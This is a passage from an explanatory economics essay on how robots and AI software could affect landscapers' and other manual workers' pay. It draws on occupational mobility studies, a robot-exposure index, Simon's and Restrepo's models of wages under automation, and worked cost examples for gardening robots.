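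In this scenario, employment at first absorbs less than a third of the fall in demand, and another third takes decades. Pay in the exposed occupations drops sharply until 2030 and then partly recovers. Moving makes up for about a third of the loss, compared with about half when automation came gradually. (Both shares are higher than the 20 per cent above because this version of the model lets people's talents change from year to year, so a move pays off more often.)

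A fall in demand that would cut pay by 30 per cent if no workers changed jobs would lower relative pay by about 10 per cent if automation were gradual, and by more than 20 per cent at first if it were sudden.

Fan's scenario is about AI software and office workers. Manual workers seem to have fewer good alternatives than office workers, so a sudden change would be worse for them. But robots should spread more slowly than software, because factories have to build each one, while a company can give a new AI model to millions of users within days. Waymo's fleet, for example, is still small after years of commercial service. Landscapers therefore probably have more time to prepare than the office workers in Fan's scenario.

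### What German careers show

German records support Fan's main point but not the idea that manual workers are the least mobile. *The Impact of Labour Demand Shocks When Occupational Labour Supplies Are Heterogeneous* (Böhm, Etheridge and Irastorza-Fadrique, 2025) uses workers' moves between 120 occupations from 1975 to 1984 to work out which jobs are close alternatives. It then examines how pay and employment changed between 1985 and 2010 among men working full-time in West Germany.

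On average, a 1 per cent rise in an occupation's pay increased its employment by about 2.1 per cent. The response ranged from 0.3 per cent for doctors and pharmacists to 3.8 per cent for nursery teachers, and was about 3.5 per cent for kitchen and hotel helpers. Occupations that require a degree or a licence were the least flexible. Fan finds cognitive jobs the most flexible, but Fan's figure of 4.8 describes moves among cognitive jobs in general, while the German figures describe how easily people enter or leave one particular occupation. Entry requirements keep most people out of medicine, even those with strong analytical skills.

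The German result is more encouraging for landscapers, since workers in jobs with few entry requirements seem to change occupation fairly easily. But demand tends to fall at the same time in the jobs they can easily move to. In Germany, demand fell both for drivers and in the jobs they most often moved to, such as driving trains or other transport equipment. Drivers therefore mostly stayed in driving and took large cuts in relative pay. Böhm and colleagues found that the drivers' experience was the more typical one. Because demand fell in similar jobs at the same time, pay differences between occupations widened more than they otherwise would have.

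The researchers also projected changes after 2022, using expert judgements of how much of each occupation's work existing technology could do. In the projection, machine operators' relative pay falls so much that some of them move to quite different work, including driving and building. The experts made those judgements before the current generation of robots and robotaxis. If robots reached driving and building too, machine operators would lose two of the main kinds of work they could move into, and their pay would have to fall further.

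### Which jobs the robots could reach

In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) scored 774 US occupations. They began with 16 things that robots do or might do, such as grasping objects, moving over ground and planning a route. An AI model rated how closely each of these relates to 52 human abilities, such as manual dexterity. An occupation's score is the average of these ratings, weighted towards the abilities it uses most.

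Pile-driver operators rank first for exposure. The top 20 also includes heavy-truck drivers, sewing machine operators, people who clean vehicles, and tree trimmers. Most of the bottom 20 are university teachers. Landscapers belong to the building and grounds family, which is the sixth most exposed of 22 job families.

The table compares that family with others a landscaper might move to. A score of 0 is the average for all occupations, and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The last column gives an existing index of how closely each family's work relates to AI language software.

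| Job family | Possible jobs for a landscaper | Exposure to robots | Exposure to AI software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Construction | Electrician, labourer | +1.12 | −1.33 |
| Transport and moving goods | Truck driver, warehouse worker | +1.01 | −0.73 |
| Installation and repair | Mower mechanic | +0.92 | −0.84 |
| Building and grounds | Janitor, tree worker, pest control worker | +0.69 | −1.12 |
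| Food preparation | Kitchen worker | +0.22 | −0.77 |
| Health care support | Nursing assistant | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| Office support | Receptionist | −0.69 | +0.69 |
| Sales | Shop assistant | −1.00 | +0.62 |

Nearly all the better-paid jobs a landscaper could move into are in job families at least as exposed to robots as landscaping. Tree work and truck driving, two of the likelier steps up, are both among the 20 most exposed families. But the table shows only the average for each family, and an electrician who rewires old houses may be much harder to replace than one who installs the same panel all day.

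Office and sales jobs are less exposed to robots but more exposed to AI software. Across the 22 job families, the rankings by robot exposure and AI exposure are almost exact opposites, with a correlation of −0.93. Health care support is the main exception in the table, with average exposure to robots and below-average exposure to AI. This and the experience of Japan's nursing homes suggest that care work may be the safest option for displaced manual workers, though it pays poorly.

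Exposure is higher in low-paid work, averaging +0.23 in the lowest-paid twentieth of occupations and −0.65 in the best-paid twentieth. The difference by education is larger, from +0.85 in jobs that require the least schooling to −1.22 in those that require the most. Some highly exposed jobs, such as driving trucks or operating cranes, pay quite well for people without a degree. A wave of robots would therefore threaten both landscapers' current jobs and many of the jobs they hope to move up to. Computers, by contrast, mostly spared low-paid service work after 1980.

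The six most exposed families employ about 34 million people in the occupations that appear in both indexes, over a quarter of the total. If robots displaced a tenth of these workers, 3.4 million people would need new work, compared with 119,000 if robots displaced a tenth of landscapers alone.

Sartor and colleagues describe these scores as an upper limit, because the scores take no account of what robots cost, how well they work today or what the law allows. Airline pilots, for example, are in the top 20, although few passengers are likely to accept a plane without a pilot soon. A high score also doesn't show whether a robot would replace workers or help them. Because an AI model supplied the ratings, the order of the occupations is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. The index is decent evidence that robots able to do one manual job would be relevant to many others, but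 it can't show when such robots will arrive.

### Whether AI will send office workers into manual jobs

AI could lower landscapers' pay even if it did no landscaping, by pushing office workers into manual work. Computers had this effect on a modest scale after 1980, when they pushed some office and factory workers into service jobs.

There are so many office workers that even a small share of them moving into cleaning or gardening could lower pay in those jobs. Office support occupations in the two indexes employ 17.4 million people, compared with 4.5 million in building and grounds occupations. If 2 per cent of the office workers took up cleaning or gardening, the number of people in those jobs would grow by nearly 8 per cent. With demand unchanged and both elasticities set to 1, as in the earlier supply-and-demand examples, pay in those jobs would fall by about 4 per cent.

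Fan projects the opposite effect for AI. In the model, AI raises relative pay in the jobs it affects least, many of them manual, because few office workers are suited to them. The low elasticity of 1.1 between one kind of skill and another protects manual workers from that competition, but it also makes it hard for them to move to other kinds of work when robots arrive.

The projection is probably too reassuring about the least demanding jobs. Its estimates of who can move come from decades when office work was mostly growing, and its model leaves out unemployment. A laid-off clerk with savings may hold out for another office job, but one who has been out of work for a year may take a cleaning job despite being badly suited to it. Cleaning and mowing are also much easier to enter than skilled manual trades, so if office workers move into manual work, janitors and landscapers are likely to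 face more new competition than electricians.

### Why average pay could still rise

Fan and Böhm and colleagues study how occupations fare relative to each other, not whether pay rises overall. Some economists argue that machines should raise average pay in the long run.

*Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019) shows that new technology is unlikely to lower every worker's pay, and that average pay will rise if investment goods, such as machines and buildings, get cheaper relative to consumer goods. The economics blog Digitopoly traces the core of the argument to a simpler version in a 1965 book by Herbert Simon.

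Suppose producing $100 worth of goods takes four hours of labour and $20 of capital costs. Competition between firms leaves no extra profit, so the remaining $80 goes to the workers, who earn $20 an hour. A new machine then lets firms produce the same goods with one hour of labour and $60 of capital costs. Any firm that uses it at the old wage makes a profit of $20, so firms expand and compete for workers until pay reaches $40 an hour. The three hours saved go into producing more goods.

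The outcome depends on several assumptions:

- **Capital is available at a steady cost.** If the rush to buy machines raised capital costs by 36 per cent, the new method would leave only about $18 for the hour of labour. The old method would leave about $18 an hour too, so firms would use both and workers would earn less than before.
- **Labour is the only thing in fixed supply.** If production also needs land, landowners can take some of the gain by raising rents.
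- **Firms compete.** A company with a monopoly on the machine could keep the $20 as profit.
- **Workers can move freely.** Simon's version has only one kind of worker, so the people the machine displaces can take any of the new jobs.

In a comment on the Digitopoly post, the economist Ben Moll challenged the first assumption. In his model with Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo, savers provide more capital only if they get a higher return, so the result does not hold.

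The last assumption matters most to landscapers. When Caselli and Manning allow for different types of worker, new technology can greatly change their relative pay. If people could move freely between types of work, they would leave low-paid work until the gap closed, and a rise in average pay would reach everyone. The evidence from the United States and Germany suggests they can't move that freely, particularly when similar jobs shrink together. Average pay could therefore rise for decades while landscapers' pay fell.

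### When computing sets the value of work

Simon's workers gain because production still needs them. Restrepo's model from the first section describes what happens once machines can do everything. The argument goes in steps:

1. Computers learn to do all useful work, given enough computing. For physical work they control machines, and "computing" then stands for a mixture of computing and energy.
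2. The amount of computing keeps growing, while the number of people does not.
3. Some work is essential for growth, such as producing food and energy. If only people could do it, it would hold back the whole economy and its price would rise until automating it paid. Machines therefore end up doing all essential work, sometimes alongside people.
4. An hour of human work is then worth the computing it saves. If a gardener's hour would take 50 units of computing, and each unit could produce 50 cents' worth of something else, the gardener earns $25.
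5. As computing grows, the economy grows with it, but the gardener still saves only 50 units an hour and still earns $25.

Some inessential work, perhaps in hospitality or the arts, may stay entirely human, but the same limit applies to its pay.

Workers' share of income shrinks towards zero even though their pay does not fall. Suppose all human work is worth 100 units of computing. Workers get at most half of all income when machines also supply 100 units, and at most 1 per cent when machines supply 9,900.

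That point may be a long way off. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ calculations a second and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸, so the computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, a tiny fraction of the world's workforce. But the estimates for the brain are very rough, and software may need far less computing than a brain to do a particular job.

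Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before such machines existed. Suppose people could produce $20 worth of goods an hour without the machines. If their pay in the automated economy averaged only $15, a group of them could set up a separate zone, work without the machines and earn $20. Competition should therefore keep average pay from falling below $20. The argument doesn't guarantee the pay of any single occupation, such as landscaping, because the zone would need people with a mixture of skills, including growing food.

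Whether pay changes gradually or suddenly depends on what holds automation back. If computing is scarce, firms automate one task at a time and total pay rises smoothly. If know-how is missing, pay can drop suddenly when someone works out how to automate the last task that workers still do better. Know-how seems to be the main obstacle for gardening robots, because motors and cameras are already on sale but nobody has made a robot that can tend a whole garden well. Once someone does, any drop in pay should be less sudden because the robots will take time to build.

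### What critics dispute

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are much less certain than Restrepo that workers would gain. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no such machines, but today's economy is already partly automated. Going from partial to full automation could remove the expert tasks that still support many people's pay. The owners of AI companies could also become rich enough to gain political control, and then workers might not receive even the value of what they produce. Restrepo suggests sharing the income from computing through payments to everyone or by treating computing as a public resource.

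Thompson and colleagues also expect the transition to be slow, because a machine that can do a job may still cost more than a person. They cite a 2024 estimate that people would remain cheaper than computer vision systems for some tasks for decades, even if the systems' costs halved every year. AI has improved quickly since then, but the estimate is consistent with the slow spread of robotic mowers in the United States.

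### Land, energy and robot hardware

The argument for a separate zone also fails if people need something that the machines need too. Suppose each worker in the zone produces $20 worth of goods an hour and pays $2 of that in land rent. If robot owners want the land for warehouses and solar farms and bid the rent up to $8, the worker keeps $12 instead of $18. Restrepo acknowledges this problem but expects AI to help people obtain more energy and make better use of land. In the model, wages and rents combined would still rise, which helps workers who own land, but a landscaper who rents a flat would have to pay the higher rents.

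Scarce robot hardware instead helps keep landscapers' pay up, because it makes the robots they compete with more expensive. In a made-up example, a gardening robot costs $40,000, lasts 10,000 working hours and works as fast as a person, so the hardware costs $4 an hour. Computing, repairs and electricity add another $3, so a landscaper doing the same work could earn at most about $7 an hour.

| Change | Most a landscaper could earn |
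| --- | --- |
| None | $7.00 |
| A shortage of parts doubles the robot's price | $11.00 |
| The robot works at half a person's speed | $14.00 |
| The price of electricity triples | $7.30 |
| Robots build robots, and the price falls to $10,000 | $4.00 |

The electricity row assumes that the robot uses one kilowatt at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which costs 15 cents an hour. Energy costs would therefore do little to protect gardeners' pay unless energy became far more expensive, which would also raise gardeners' heating and food bills. The robot's speed and price matter much more. If rare minerals or factory capacity limited the number of robots, owners would send them first to the jobs where they earned the most. Robots might then reach gardens later, just as Waymo's cars reached large cities before small towns.

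Whether a landscaper earning $7 an hour would be poorer also depends on prices. Robots that could tend gardens could probably also grow food, deliver it and build houses, which would make those things cheaper. But rent, which already takes a large part of a low-paid worker's income, might fall less, because robots couldn't make more land in cities where people want to live.
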